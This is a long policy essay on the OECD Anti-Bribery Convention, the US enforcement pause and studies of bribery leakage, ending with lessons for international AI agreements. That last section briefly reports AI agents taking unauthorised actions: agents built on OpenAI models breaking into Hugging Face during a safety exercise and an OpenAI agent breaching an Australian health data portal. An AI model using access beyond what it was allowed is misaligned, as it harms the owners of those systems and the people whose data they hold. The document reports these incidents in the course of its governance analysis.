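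This defence is not very persuasive. Prosecutors may use that discretion only for professional reasons, which do not include the competitiveness of their country's exporters. Suppose an American company bribes a minister and the only losers are a German competitor and the minister's own citizens. Prosecutors would give the case lower priority because the bribe harmed no American company, but they would give the same bribe by the German company higher priority if an American bidder had lost. They would be treating the same conduct differently because of its effect on American business, which is what Article 5 was meant to prevent.

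The Smartmatic case raises a different problem under the article, which also forbids decisions based on who the suspect is. Supporters of Trump had accused Smartmatic, without evidence, of helping to rig the 2020 election. The department had charged former executives before Trump returned to office, so the alleged bribery may well be real. But it added the company itself in October 2025, under an administration with a grudge against it. In March 2026 Smartmatic's parent company asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive and selective.

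### The Working Group's response

Transparency International (2025) wrote to the Working Group nine days after the order to express deep concern. At the March plenary the United States explained the order orally, and other Parties expressed concerns about what it meant for the Convention. According to media reports cited in Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025), some of these concerns were about whether the order violated American obligations under the treaty. The group invited the United States to report back in June, and the regular American update on current cases was also postponed until then.

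Ethixbase360's *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar*, from a company that sells compliance services, notes that the guidelines appeared around the time of the June plenary. The end of the pause certainly made the meeting easier for the American delegation. But the department may simply have finished its review early, and the guidelines show little sign of concern about the Convention.

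The group had few warning signs before the order. In an earlier evaluation, it had praised the United States as a prominent enforcer. The country's commitment was not in doubt, so it was sensible that the recommendations described in Mondaq's *OECD Working Group Commends US Efforts To Improve FCPA Enforcement* were mostly about details, such as keeping better data on how authorities discover cases.

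The group's stronger measures also seem unlikely to work. Letters and high-level missions rely on ministers being reluctant to defend their record, but this administration announced its policy publicly and is proud of it. A warning to check American companies more carefully would depend partly on American banks acting on it. Delegates also cannot embarrass a government that has stopped paying attention, so the retreat from the group's work that Bonucci and Daniel describe weakens peer pressure further.

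### The argument about competitiveness

One argument for the American policy is that other countries have done little to punish foreign bribery. Sixteen Parties have never punished anyone for it, and up to a third of world exports come from countries outside the Convention, including China and India. American companies pay for lawyers, internal investigations and compliance staff, and may lose contracts to competitors that pay bribes. If American prosecutors policed the world's exporters for two decades while most governments left the work to them, American voters could reasonably ask why this should continue. Because prosecutors have limited time, it also makes some sense for them to concentrate on cartels or on foreign companies that cheat American ones.

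In the two-country example, a country always gains 10 by not policing its exporters. The competitiveness argument is therefore correct as long as the other country does not react.

Bonucci and Daniel reply that the other country will react. They describe the American argument as the reasoning about competitiveness that prevailed everywhere before 1997. A government that is lenient with its own exporters invites every other government to do the same, and in the example both countries then get 30 instead of 50. The United States pressed for the Convention to escape this position.

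A further objection is that the FCPA restrained America's competitors as well as American companies. Siemens, Alstom, BAE and Airbus all paid large American penalties, so a general pause frees some of the foreign companies that American exporters complain about. The guidelines partly address this by giving priority to bribery that harms American companies. If prosecutors pursued such cases vigorously, foreign companies would face as much risk as before and American ones less, which might suit the United States for a while. But other governments would then have good reason to see the FCPA as a trade weapon, and might stop sending evidence or prosecute American companies in return.

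The American complaint about unequal enforcement is fair, but it is a reason to press other Parties harder. The obvious place to do so is the Working Group, where the United States has less standing now that its own record is in question.

### Whether other countries can take over

The American retreat is a useful test of the rival explanations for progress. If other governments prosecuted mainly because they feared American cases, their efforts should weaken over the next few years, but if peer review and domestic opinion mattered more, those efforts should continue.

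It is an imperfect test because the threat of American prosecution remains. Congress has not changed the FCPA, and a later administration could prosecute bribes that companies pay today, provided it acts within the time limit. The Scoular settlement, for example, covered payments that began in 2013. A cautious European company would not dismantle its controls over a policy change that might last four years. And since the guidelines single out foreign companies that harm American competitors, some exporters may feel more exposed.

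Britain, France and Switzerland tried to show that they would continue enforcement by announcing their taskforce in March 2025, the month after the order. The taskforce has some value if its members decide early who will investigate what, but without shared jurisdiction it cannot replace an authority that could single-handedly bring a foreign company to negotiate.

Switzerland shows how fragile such an arrangement may be. MLex's *Switzerland risks diminished role in foreign-bribery enforcement, OECD group says* (2025) reported that the Working Group sent a high-level mission there in June 2025 and warned that the country risked losing its leading role. The group wanted heavier fines for companies and protection for whistleblowers. Swiss law caps the fine for a company at 5 million francs, although the authorities can also confiscate profits. A company that feared an American penalty of several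 hundred million dollars had a strong reason to settle with every authority at once, but a Swiss fine alone is much less frightening.

The European Union has also adopted an anti-corruption directive, which its members must put into national law. If a member fails to do so, the European Commission can sue it and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually impose fines, powers the OECD lacks. This may get laws passed faster than the Working Group could through years of requests to slow legislators. But it will be much harder to prove in court that a country with a good law has too few investigators, so the directive is likely to help most with getting laws passed, where the OECD system was already strongest.

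The cases so far are mildly encouraging. France apparently worked with Estonia and Ukraine, but without the United States, to reach a settlement with a company. This settlement does not seem to be among the OECD's 31 cases, perhaps because Estonia and Ukraine helped without punishing the company themselves. Britain has a new deferred prosecution agreement, and Bonucci and Daniel report that Switzerland has kept up its cases against companies. Miller & Chevalier report that Indonesia and Singapore have obtained substantial penalties from companies. Enforcement is weakening in Brazil, once the second most active country in co-ordinated settlements, as its courts continue to overturn major convictions from the Lava Jato investigation into bribery at the state oil company.

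Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to accede to the Convention in 2025, even after the American order. Indonesia and Thailand hope to become OECD members, which requires joining the Convention, so their requests are better evidence of the OECD's appeal than of enthusiasm for prosecuting exporters.

In October 2026, Brazil announced a settlement with KBBS, a Swiss maker of banknote printing equipment, which agreed to pay about 69 million reais over payments to Brazilian officials between 2008 and 2011. KBBS had already settled related conduct with Switzerland in 2017 and now plans to ask for part of its Swiss payments back. Fifteen years after the last bribe, the two countries were still working out who should get the money. Because cases can take this long, if the American retreat makes other governments less willing to open them, the effect may not be visible in the conviction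 figures until the 2030s.

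## Whether companies pay fewer bribes

The Convention is supposed to make companies pay fewer bribes, and convictions are only a means to that end. It is much harder to find out whether companies pay fewer bribes than to count convictions.

### Why bribes are hard to count

Both sides of a bribe try to hide it, so the number of prosecutions depends as much on prosecutors' efforts as on how many bribes companies pay. Suppose companies from one country pay 100 bribes a year and prosecutors discover two. If the companies pay only 50 a few years later but better-funded prosecutors discover five, the number of cases more than doubles while bribery halves. Ranking countries by their number of cases could therefore make those with diligent prosecutors look more corrupt than the rest.

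Popular corruption indexes rely on the opinions of business people and experts, so they measure reputations rather than payments. Researchers can also ask companies directly, but a company that has paid a bribe may lie or refuse to answer. The Convention makes this worse because it gives companies more reason to fear admitting a bribe. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, looked at a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. The share of companies from Parties that skipped a direct question about bribes rose from about 26 per cent just before Phase 3 of the reviews began to 33 per cent just afterwards. Anyone who relied on that question could have mistaken companies' greater caution for a drop in bribery.

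### Counting bribes without a confession

Jensen and Malesky got around this with a list question. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 companies into two halves. The first 100 companies get a list of three harmless activities and report how many they have done, but not which ones. The other 100 get the same list with a fourth item, paying a bribe. If the first half reports 160 activities in total and the second half reports 185, the extra 25 are probably bribes, so about a quarter of the companies paid one. A company's answer reveals that it paid a bribe only if the answer is "four", because any lower number could consist entirely of harmless activities.

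In the Vietnamese survey, the harmless items were following the procedures on the official website, hiring a local consulting or law firm, and looking for a domestic partner that was already registered. The sensitive item was paying an "informal charge" to speed up registration. Companies given the short list reported 1.629 activities on average, and companies given the long list reported 1.882. The difference suggests that 25.3 per cent of companies had paid a bribe to register.

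This method protects respondents but gives a less precise estimate, because the two halves also differ a little by chance in how many harmless things they have done. Even with more than 5,000 companies, the true figure could plausibly be between about 20 and 31 per cent. The question also misses some bribes, because a company whose law firm paid the official could truthfully report only that it had hired a law firm.

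### Foreign companies in Vietnam

Vietnam is a good place for such a study because companies from Parties compete there with many companies from elsewhere. Parties, including Japan and South Korea, were home to 59 per cent of the foreign investors, and most of the others came from Taiwan, China and Singapore. Taiwan is particularly useful for the comparison because its dispute with China makes it hard for it to join any international organisation, so its absence from the Convention need not reflect its attitude to bribery.

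Jensen and Malesky compared companies that registered before 2010 with those that registered later. They chose 2010 because the Working Group had just published the schedule for Phase 3, the first round to focus on enforcement. The Phase 3 reports discussed how governments had handled particular companies' cases, so a company could be embarrassed even if prosecutors in its home country did nothing. The table shows the results before adjusting for differences between the companies.

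| Companies that paid a bribe to register | Registered before 2010 | Registered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Parties | 30% | 23% | −7 points |
| From other countries | 22% | 27% | +5 points |

This design, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another, so that lasting differences between the groups, such as wealth or culture, cancel out. Bribery by companies from Parties fell by 12 points relative to bribery by other companies, a result only just distinguishable from chance. After Jensen and Malesky adjusted for industry, company size and similar factors, the relative fall was 19.3 points and the evidence was stronger.

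Only about 5 of those 19.3 points come from companies from Parties bribing less. The other 14.4 come from a rise in bribery by the other companies. Jensen and Malesky assume that without Phase 3, bribery by companies from Parties would have risen too, since Vietnam's entry into the WTO in 2007 had made its market more lucrative. This may be right, but if the Convention itself caused the others to bribe more, the comparison exaggerates how much it restrained companies from Parties.

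Enforcement at home seems to have mattered. Companies' bribery fell by about 8 points where their home government had investigated or punished at least some foreign bribery. Where it had done nothing, their bribery stayed roughly the same while the outsiders' rose. Jensen and Malesky attribute this second result to reputation, because a company that appears in a critical report may lose partners or licences in other countries. In their main model, the estimate for this second group was too imprecise to exclude chance. They get a clearer result from Japanese and South Korean companies, whose governments enforced very little. Bribery by these companies fell by 21 points relative to bribery by Taiwanese and Singaporean ones.

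It is less certain that Phase 3 was responsible. The OECD Council had adopted a stronger recommendation in November 2009, companies had recently seen Siemens penalised over bribery, and Britain passed its Bribery Act in April 2010. Among British companies in Vietnam, the estimated share that bribed fell from 45 to 24 per cent, a fall that Jensen and Malesky themselves connect with the Act. Their study is therefore better evidence that tougher enforcement works than that peer review does, though the reviews helped bring about the British law.

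The study also provides better evidence on small payments than on large ones. Some of the registration bribes may have been facilitation payments, which the Convention does not ban, though Jensen and Malesky reply that others bought access to restricted industries. A second list question was about commissions paid to officials in return for government contracts. About 19 per cent of the companies that competed for such contracts had paid one. Companies from Parties seemed less likely to do so, but the difference did not hold in every version of the analysis. The question covered only the past year, so it could not be used to compare behaviour before and after 2010.

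### Why competitors might bribe more

The rise in bribery among companies from outside the Convention surprised Jensen and Malesky. They suggested that bribery might have been growing throughout Vietnam, or that officials had demanded more from these companies to make up for lost income. A third possibility was that the Convention had driven Parties' investors away and left some industries less competitive.

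*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) turned the third idea into a formal model. Companies decide whether to enter a foreign market, and each one earns less as more enter. A bribe guarantees entry but costs money, and a treaty raises this cost only for the companies it covers.

A hypothetical market yields $12 million in profit, which its companies share equally, and each must pay a $2.5 million bribe to enter. Four companies enter and receive $3 million each. A fifth stays out because its entry would reduce each share to $2.4 million, less than the bribe. Two of the four come from countries that police bribery. The other two, and two more companies waiting to enter, come from countries that do not.

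Now the policed companies face an expected penalty of $2 million on top of the bribe. Entering costs them $4.5 million and brings in $3 million, so they leave, and the two companies that were waiting take their places. The policed companies have stopped bribing, but officials still collect four bribes. If only one company had been waiting, officials would have collected three. Leakage therefore depends on how many unpoliced competitors are ready to enter.

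The full model also lets companies enter honestly or pay a local firm to bribe for them. In the Vietnamese survey data, Chapman and colleagues found that companies from countries that enforced the Convention were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. The Convention forbids this too, but the list question counted only direct payments, so part of the apparent fall in bribery may come from companies that switched to bribing through subcontractors.

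Other evidence fits the model better. After Phase 3 began, the share of new investors in Vietnam that came from enforcing countries fell, and the share from non-Parties and weak enforcers rose. The more productive companies also bribed less. If they leave and less productive competitors replace them, the Vietnamese public may be worse off, because officials would still take bribes and the companies paying them would do worse work.

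Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary of this research, claims that the rise among outsiders was large enough to cancel out the fall among companies from Parties. A rough calculation shows that this depends on whether the figures are adjusted. If 59 per cent of investors come from Parties, the unadjusted figures in the table imply that bribery fell by about 2 points overall, while the adjusted figures imply that it rose by about 3. It is therefore unclear from the survey whether Vietnamese officials received more bribes or fewer.

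### A worldwide test

Chapman and colleagues had data only from Vietnam, where policed and unpoliced companies compete intensely. In a January 2026 working paper, *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci looked for the same pattern across 195 countries and territories.

They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. To avoid confusing bribery with enforcement, they set aside the 787 cases that first came to light in the briber's home country. That left 658 cases:

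| Where the case first came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The country where the company allegedly paid the bribe | 307 |
| The United States, as a third country | 231 |
| Another third country | 120 |

A French company's bribe in Nigeria would count, for example, if Nigerian or American authorities uncovered it first, but not if French prosecutors did. A single large payment counts as one case, and so does a series of small payments to customs officers over several years. Just over half of the 658 cases had ended in a conviction, a settlement or something similar.

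Crippa and colleagues treat a country's companies as policed from the year its Phase 3 review began. They chose this year partly because Parties brought 641 cases from 2010 to 2014, up from 259 in the previous five years. They use the same difference-in-differences design as the Vietnamese study. Because countries entered Phase 3 in different years, a simple calculation could compare latecomers with countries already policed. They therefore use six newer statistical methods alongside the standard one, and all give similar results.

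Before Phase 3, the number of cases from the two groups of countries moved roughly in parallel. Two years after a country entered Phase 3, cases involving its companies had begun to fall relative to cases from the other group, and from the fourth year the fall was mostly steady. By the sixth year, the relative fall was about one case per country per year. No such change appeared after Phase 2, which fits the authors' view that companies began to worry only when the reviews turned to enforcement.

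### How bribery can fall by 135 per cent

Countries that entered Phase 3 had averaged 0.74 cases a year beforehand, so the paper describes the relative fall of about one case as a reduction of 135 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because it is the change in the difference between two groups, divided by the Phase 3 countries' earlier average.

Suppose bribery cases from policed countries fall from 0.74 to 0.24 a year, while cases from other countries rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Cases from policed countries have then fallen by 1.00 relative to cases from other countries, which is 135 per cent of their starting level of 0.74. Half of that relative fall comes from the rise in other countries, and cases from policed countries have fallen by only about two-thirds.

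The average of 0.74 may also be the wrong baseline. The data end in 2019, so the estimate for the sixth year can only come from countries that entered Phase 3 by 2013. These include Canada, Britain and France, which probably have more cases than a typical Party because they have many large exporters. If this group fell from 1.5 cases a year to 0.5, the drop would again be 135 per cent of 0.74, even if nothing changed among the outsiders.

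This second explanation probably accounts for much of the excess. If 0.74 were the right figure for comparison, even a complete end to bribery by policed companies would leave 0.26 of the relative fall unexplained. To account for the rest, cases from each of the more than 150 other countries would have to rise by an average of 0.26 a year. That would add about 40 cases a year, but the whole set of 658 cases averages 33 a year.

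### Where competition is strongest

To separate restraint from leakage, Crippa and colleagues measured how strongly each country's exporters compete with unpoliced ones in each foreign market. They multiply the similarity of two countries' exports by the rival's share of the market's imports. If the similarity between Italian and Chinese exports is 0.5 (an invented number) and China supplies 30 per cent of the Philippines' imports, China's score as a competitor of Italy there is 0.15. Germany, with a similarity of 0.8 but only 5 per cent of imports, would score 0.04. The total competition that Italian companies face from unpoliced exporters in the Philippines is the sum of the scores of all rivals that have not entered Phase 3.

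The authors then divided pairs of countries, such as Italy and the Philippines, into three equal groups. A typical pair without Phase 3 had 0.0007 cases a year, or about one case a year for every 1,400 pairs.

| Competition from unpoliced companies | Relative fall in cases per pair | As a share of the average | Part attributed to restraint | Part attributed to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0007 | 100% | 0.0007 | None |
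| Medium | 0.0010 | 143% | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| High | 0.0020 | 286% | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |

The authors assume that outsiders have no reason to change their behaviour where competition is low, so the whole fall there comes from restraint by policed companies. They also assume that this restraint is equally strong everywhere, and they attribute anything above 0.0007 to leakage. Under these assumptions, outsiders in the most competitive markets added nearly two bribes for every one that policed companies gave up.

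### How far to trust the result

The assumption of equal restraint is doubtful. Companies in competitive markets may have paid more bribes before, and so had more to give up. In that case, some of what the paper calls leakage is restraint. The opposite is also possible, since companies that face ruthless competitors may be the most reluctant to stop. The paper's data are not enough to tell which is true.

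Two of the paper's checks also weaken its conclusions. When the authors divided markets into two halves instead of three groups, they found no significant fall where competition was below the median. This weakens the estimate of restraint, which comes from markets with little competition. When they left out the cases that American authorities had uncovered as a third country, the link between competition and the size of the fall became too weak to distinguish from zero. The evidence of leakage therefore depends heavily on which foreign companies the United States chose to pursue. The overall relative fall was still present without those cases.

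Because the paper excludes cases that first came to light at home, its count can also fall when home prosecutors become more active, a problem it does not resolve. Suppose somebody eventually discovers ten bribes a year by French companies. Before Phase 3, French prosecutors find three of them first and foreign authorities find seven. After Phase 3, French prosecutors become more active and find six first, leaving four for foreign authorities. The paper's count would fall from seven to four even though French companies were paying as many bribes as before. Crippa and colleagues consider home enforcement unlikely to affect which cases other countries detect first, but more active prosecutors should find more cases before foreign authorities do.

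Countries outside the Convention also account for few of the documented cases. The paper's breakdown by home country adds up to more than the total of 658, so its exact figures are unreliable, but China, with 12, is the only non-Party it lists with at least ten cases. Chinese companies may bribe rarely, or foreign authorities may seldom catch them. So few cases make it hard to be confident about a large increase.

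The paper makes it more likely that the fall in bribery was not limited to Vietnam. Its evidence for leakage is weaker, and nobody has yet confirmed it independently, since Malesky is an author of all three studies. Leakage is still plausible, because it follows from ordinary competition and matches what American companies complained about after 1977. But the evidence falls well short of showing that the Convention has increased bribery worldwide.

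### Trade and investment in corrupt countries

Other researchers have looked at where companies do business instead of counting bribes. If bribery has become riskier for companies from Parties, those companies should do less business in countries where officials expect bribes.

D'Souza's *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2009) applied this idea to exports. Countries put the Convention into law at different times, and some of the countries they exported to were more corrupt than others. If German exports to corrupt countries weakened after Germany's law took effect, while its exports to cleaner countries did not, the law is a more likely cause than a general slump in German industry. In 2008, the management scholar Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra studied foreign investment. Jensen and Malesky summarise the two studies as finding that the Convention reduced both exports to very corrupt countries and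 investment in them.

Governments record trade and investment routinely, so these studies do not depend on confessions or on crimes being detected. Their results suggest that companies took the new laws seriously even in the early years, when there were few prosecutions. But they cannot show that companies paid fewer bribes. A company may lose sales because it has stopped bribing, avoid a country because it fears being asked for a bribe, or sell through a local agent who pays the bribes. The trade figures also look the same whether or not a competitor that faces no enforcement bribes the official instead.

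The findings also vary. Jensen and Malesky mention a study by Spencer and Gomez in which the Convention seemed to work in Ghana but not in Eastern Europe, perhaps because the Eastern European survey was done while countries were still ratifying. In separate work on investment, Crippa found that anti-bribery rules do not necessarily harm the companies they cover. One reason may be that a manager who risks prison at home has a good excuse to refuse when an official asks for a bribe. That excuse helps more in a moderately corrupt country, where a company can still get a permit without paying, than in one where no company can.

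### Bringing in the outsiders

Crippa and colleagues conclude that more countries need to join the Convention or similar treaties, and that all of them need to enforce these seriously. In 2014 the OECD's then secretary-general, Ángel Gurría, called it "imperative" for every G20 country to join, and singled out China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Twelve years later, none of the four is a Party. Indonesia, Thailand and Mauritius asked to join in 2025. Ukraine joined the Working Group in December of that year but has not yet completed its accession to the Convention.

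According to the OECD, the countries in the Working Group account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 per cent of foreign investment outflows. Countries outside the group therefore have a much larger share of exports than of investment, so leakage is probably a bigger problem when a government buys trains or telephone networks from abroad than when a foreign company builds a factory.

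If the theory of leakage is right, the benefit of adding a Party depends on how often its companies compete with those already covered. China would make by far the biggest difference, Mauritius very little, and Indonesia and Thailand something in between. Even a Party that does not enforce its law might help a little, since in Vietnam bribery by companies from such countries held steady while bribery by companies from outside the Convention rose. But Taiwan, whose companies were among those that bribed more after 2010, probably could not join even if it wanted to.

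But some fear that enlargement would weaken the reviews. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, a response to Gurría's speech, agreed with the general aim but warned that rapid expansion had important drawbacks. It credited the Convention's success mainly to its rigorous reviews.

The rules for adopting reports make this a reasonable worry. No single country can block a report, but a powerful new Party would need only one ally in the group to soften or stop criticism of itself. It would also send examiners to judge other countries, and could hold up any change to the review procedures that requires consensus. Prosecutors might say less about their cases in front of a government that protects the companies under investigation. The group would also have to fit more reviews into already crowded meeting agendas.

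These dangers vary greatly with the candidate. Mauritius would have little power to intimidate other Parties, and the main drawback of admitting it would be the extra work. China would bring the largest benefit but also the largest risk, because many Parties depend on its trade and might hesitate to criticise it. Britain gave in to pressure from a valuable customer in 2006, when it ended an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia after Saudi threats.

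The Working Group can reduce the risk by asking more of countries before it admits them. Candidates are easiest to influence while they still want to join, and the Russian case shows how hard it is to remove a Party later. A new foreign bribery law should not be enough, since sixteen Parties already have laws that they have never used to punish anyone. The group could also ask for investigators with a budget and prosecutors who can open a case without a minister's permission. It would be sensible to settle the rules for Phase 5 before admitting new members, while fewer governments can block them.

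Such conditions might keep China out for a long time, and its exporters could still win contracts by paying bribes that other companies refuse to pay. But if China joined and the reviews became less critical, enforcement would probably weaken in the countries where it has had some effect. The Vietnamese study found a real fall in bribery only among companies whose governments had investigated or punished somebody for bribery, so giving up strict reviews to gain members would be a mistake.

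## What the record implies for agreements on advanced AI

Careful testing of an AI system takes time and money. A government that lets its developers skip the tests may give them an advantage over foreign competitors, much as a government that ignored bribery could help its exporters win more contracts. Some governments have passed binding laws on AI, but arrangements among competing countries or companies are still mostly voluntary.

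### Company reports under the Hiroshima code

The OECD's nearest equivalent for AI to its bribery reviews is a questionnaire for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of 11 actions for these organisations. The G7 later asked the OECD how to monitor the code's voluntary adoption, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025.

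The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and introduced a simpler questionnaire in May 2026. Its *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, and four more had appeared by 19 November. The American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both years, as has a Korean preparatory school. But the OECD's public list does not include Meta or xAI, two other large American developers, or any Chinese organisation. The OECD (2026) had listed the French developer Mistral among more than 50 organisations that pledged to use the new version. Mistral had not reported by 19 November, but it still had time because the OECD had moved the deadline for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

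The OECD publishes every report in full but hardly checks it. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat confirms that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not assess whether the answers are true. It can ask for unpublished evidence, and it can delist an organisation that gave false information or acted contrary to its own report. But the rules do not assign anyone to look for such conduct, so delisting probably depends on a journalist, employee or victim exposing it.

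The reports are still useful for comparing what organisations claim to do. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, noted that the first ones varied widely, partly because the form had little structure. The new version adds tick-box answers. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. Comparing the reports reveals this gap, but even a truthful report can describe a procedure that does not work.

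By contrast, the OECD stresses that its bribery reviews are compulsory, and outside examiners check each government's answers. The Hiroshima reports also come from companies, so no government has to explain why it failed to supervise a company.

### The White House accord and the developers' pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did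 not sign.

The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and none of the four promises requires it to publish the audit's findings. On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines will at least let the public ask whether a company has hired an auditor.

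Some developers have voluntarily promised more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a co-ordinated slowdown, and The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft backed him. The news agency ANI reported the same month that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see far more than bribery examiners do in a visit of two to four days, but only if the company cannot restrict what the evaluator sees or publishes. The dates agreed in December cover external auditors and do not mention embedded evaluators.

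OpenAI also promised to disclose incidents such as unauthorised actions by its models, even if they harm nobody. Its first six disclosures included two episodes that had happened four months earlier, in May.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

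Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would co-operate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

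Neither government has publicly offered to let the other examine how it supervises its developers. In this respect the talks are weaker than the 1994 Recommendation, which was undemanding but created a group to review governments.

### Proposals for peer review of AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would help countries meet common standards and monitor whether they did so. The paper argues that monitoring may be needed where states have reasons to undercut one another's rules. The organization would be modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), in which governments review one another's measures against money laundering, and on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. These bodies monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. The paper adds that future regulations may limit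 access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Heim and colleagues to apply FATF's method to computing power. Each state would require its cloud companies to identify their customers and keep certain records. Other states would then review whether that state enforced these rules. The main attraction is that countries could align their rules without negotiating a treaty.

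The paper warns that all such analogies have significant limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, works only with states' consent and cannot enforce anything by itself. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews the aviation and shipping agencies and concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". This seems right, if only because aircraft inspectors can apply settled standards, while AI developers are still working out how to test their systems.

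Reviewers also need national rules to review. Bribery examiners in 1999 had new statutes to assess. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes plans by the European Commission, Canada, Nigeria and Singapore to evaluate AI, but finds that none of these plans creates a duty for developers.

Outsiders can also grade countries without their consent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does this using public searches, and gives its two highest grades on AI agents only to countries that have both relevant rules and regulatory action. This approach costs little, and no government can block it. But researchers who rely on public searches cannot ask a regulator why it dropped a case, which is one of the most useful things bribery examiners do.

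### Bribery and AI compared

The AI proposals compare AI with money laundering, aviation, shipping and nuclear inspections. The comparisons with foreign bribery in this table and the discussion after it are inferences from the Convention's history, not claims in those proposals.

| Question | Foreign bribery | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains by defecting? | Exporters and their home country, mostly in money | Developers and their home country, in money and perhaps military power |
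| Can outsiders detect it? | Seldom, unless somebody talks | They can find large data centres, but not poor testing |
| Can one state punish foreign companies? | The United States did, with large fines | The United States can withhold chips, but few states can do much to American developers |
| How much lies outside the agreement? | Up to a third of world exports | Everything, as far as binding international reviews are concerned |
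| What does a late correction cost? | Mostly wasted public money | Possibly harm that nobody can undo |

Governments may gain much more from breaking an agreement on AI than from breaking one on bribery. In the two-country example, a loss of 15 from embarrassment outweighed the gain of 10 from not policing exporters. If a government thinks that leading in AI is worth 100, the same embarrassment will not deter it. The threat of later retaliation may not help much either. A country that cheated on bribery could expect others to retaliate in later years, but a government has little reason to worry about that if it expects the first country to build a superior system to stay ahead for good.

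On the other hand, careless AI development can hurt the developer's own country, whereas the damage from foreign bribery falls mostly abroad. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In the two-country example, such damage at home makes failing to police less profitable, just as embarrassment did. Governments may therefore have a stronger motive to police AI than to police bribery, provided they believe the danger is real.

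Detection is easier than for bribery in one way, because the largest AI systems need huge data centres full of specialised chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that some observers have considered international inspections of these sites. But an inspector cannot tell from counting chips whether the developer tested its model properly or ignored the results. As with bribery, outsiders may learn of a failure only from a victim. Australia, for instance, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

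American prosecutors could fine companies such as Siemens because their shares traded in the United States. In AI, Washington can put pressure on foreign companies mainly through its control over chips. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

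Losing access to chips could hurt a developer more than a fine would. But the United States uses export controls on chips to preserve its lead, so China would probably see any safety condition attached to them as another use of trade policy against it. A chip ban also produces no fine for governments to share, so they have one less reason to investigate their own companies.

Because only a few companies build the most capable systems, an AI agreement could work with far fewer members than the Convention has, but it would need the right ones. The Convention's entry-into-force rule gave no single exporter a veto, but a similar rule based on computing power might give one country a veto. If one country had 70 per cent of the relevant computing power (an invented share), the others could not reach a 60 per cent threshold without it. Customers could also undermine the agreement by switching to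 a developer in a country that has not joined.

Argentina's long delay in making companies liable for foreign bribery was bad for the countries where its companies paid bribes, but a new law could still restrain those companies afterwards. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later law can recover all the copies. Experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is, but it would be unwise to design the reviews as though every mistake could be corrected later.

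### A two-year follow-up when AI doubles every four months

Belgium's written follow-up is due two years after the Working Group adopted its report. That is reasonable for changing a bribery law or hiring investigators, but it is long for AI, which changes quickly.

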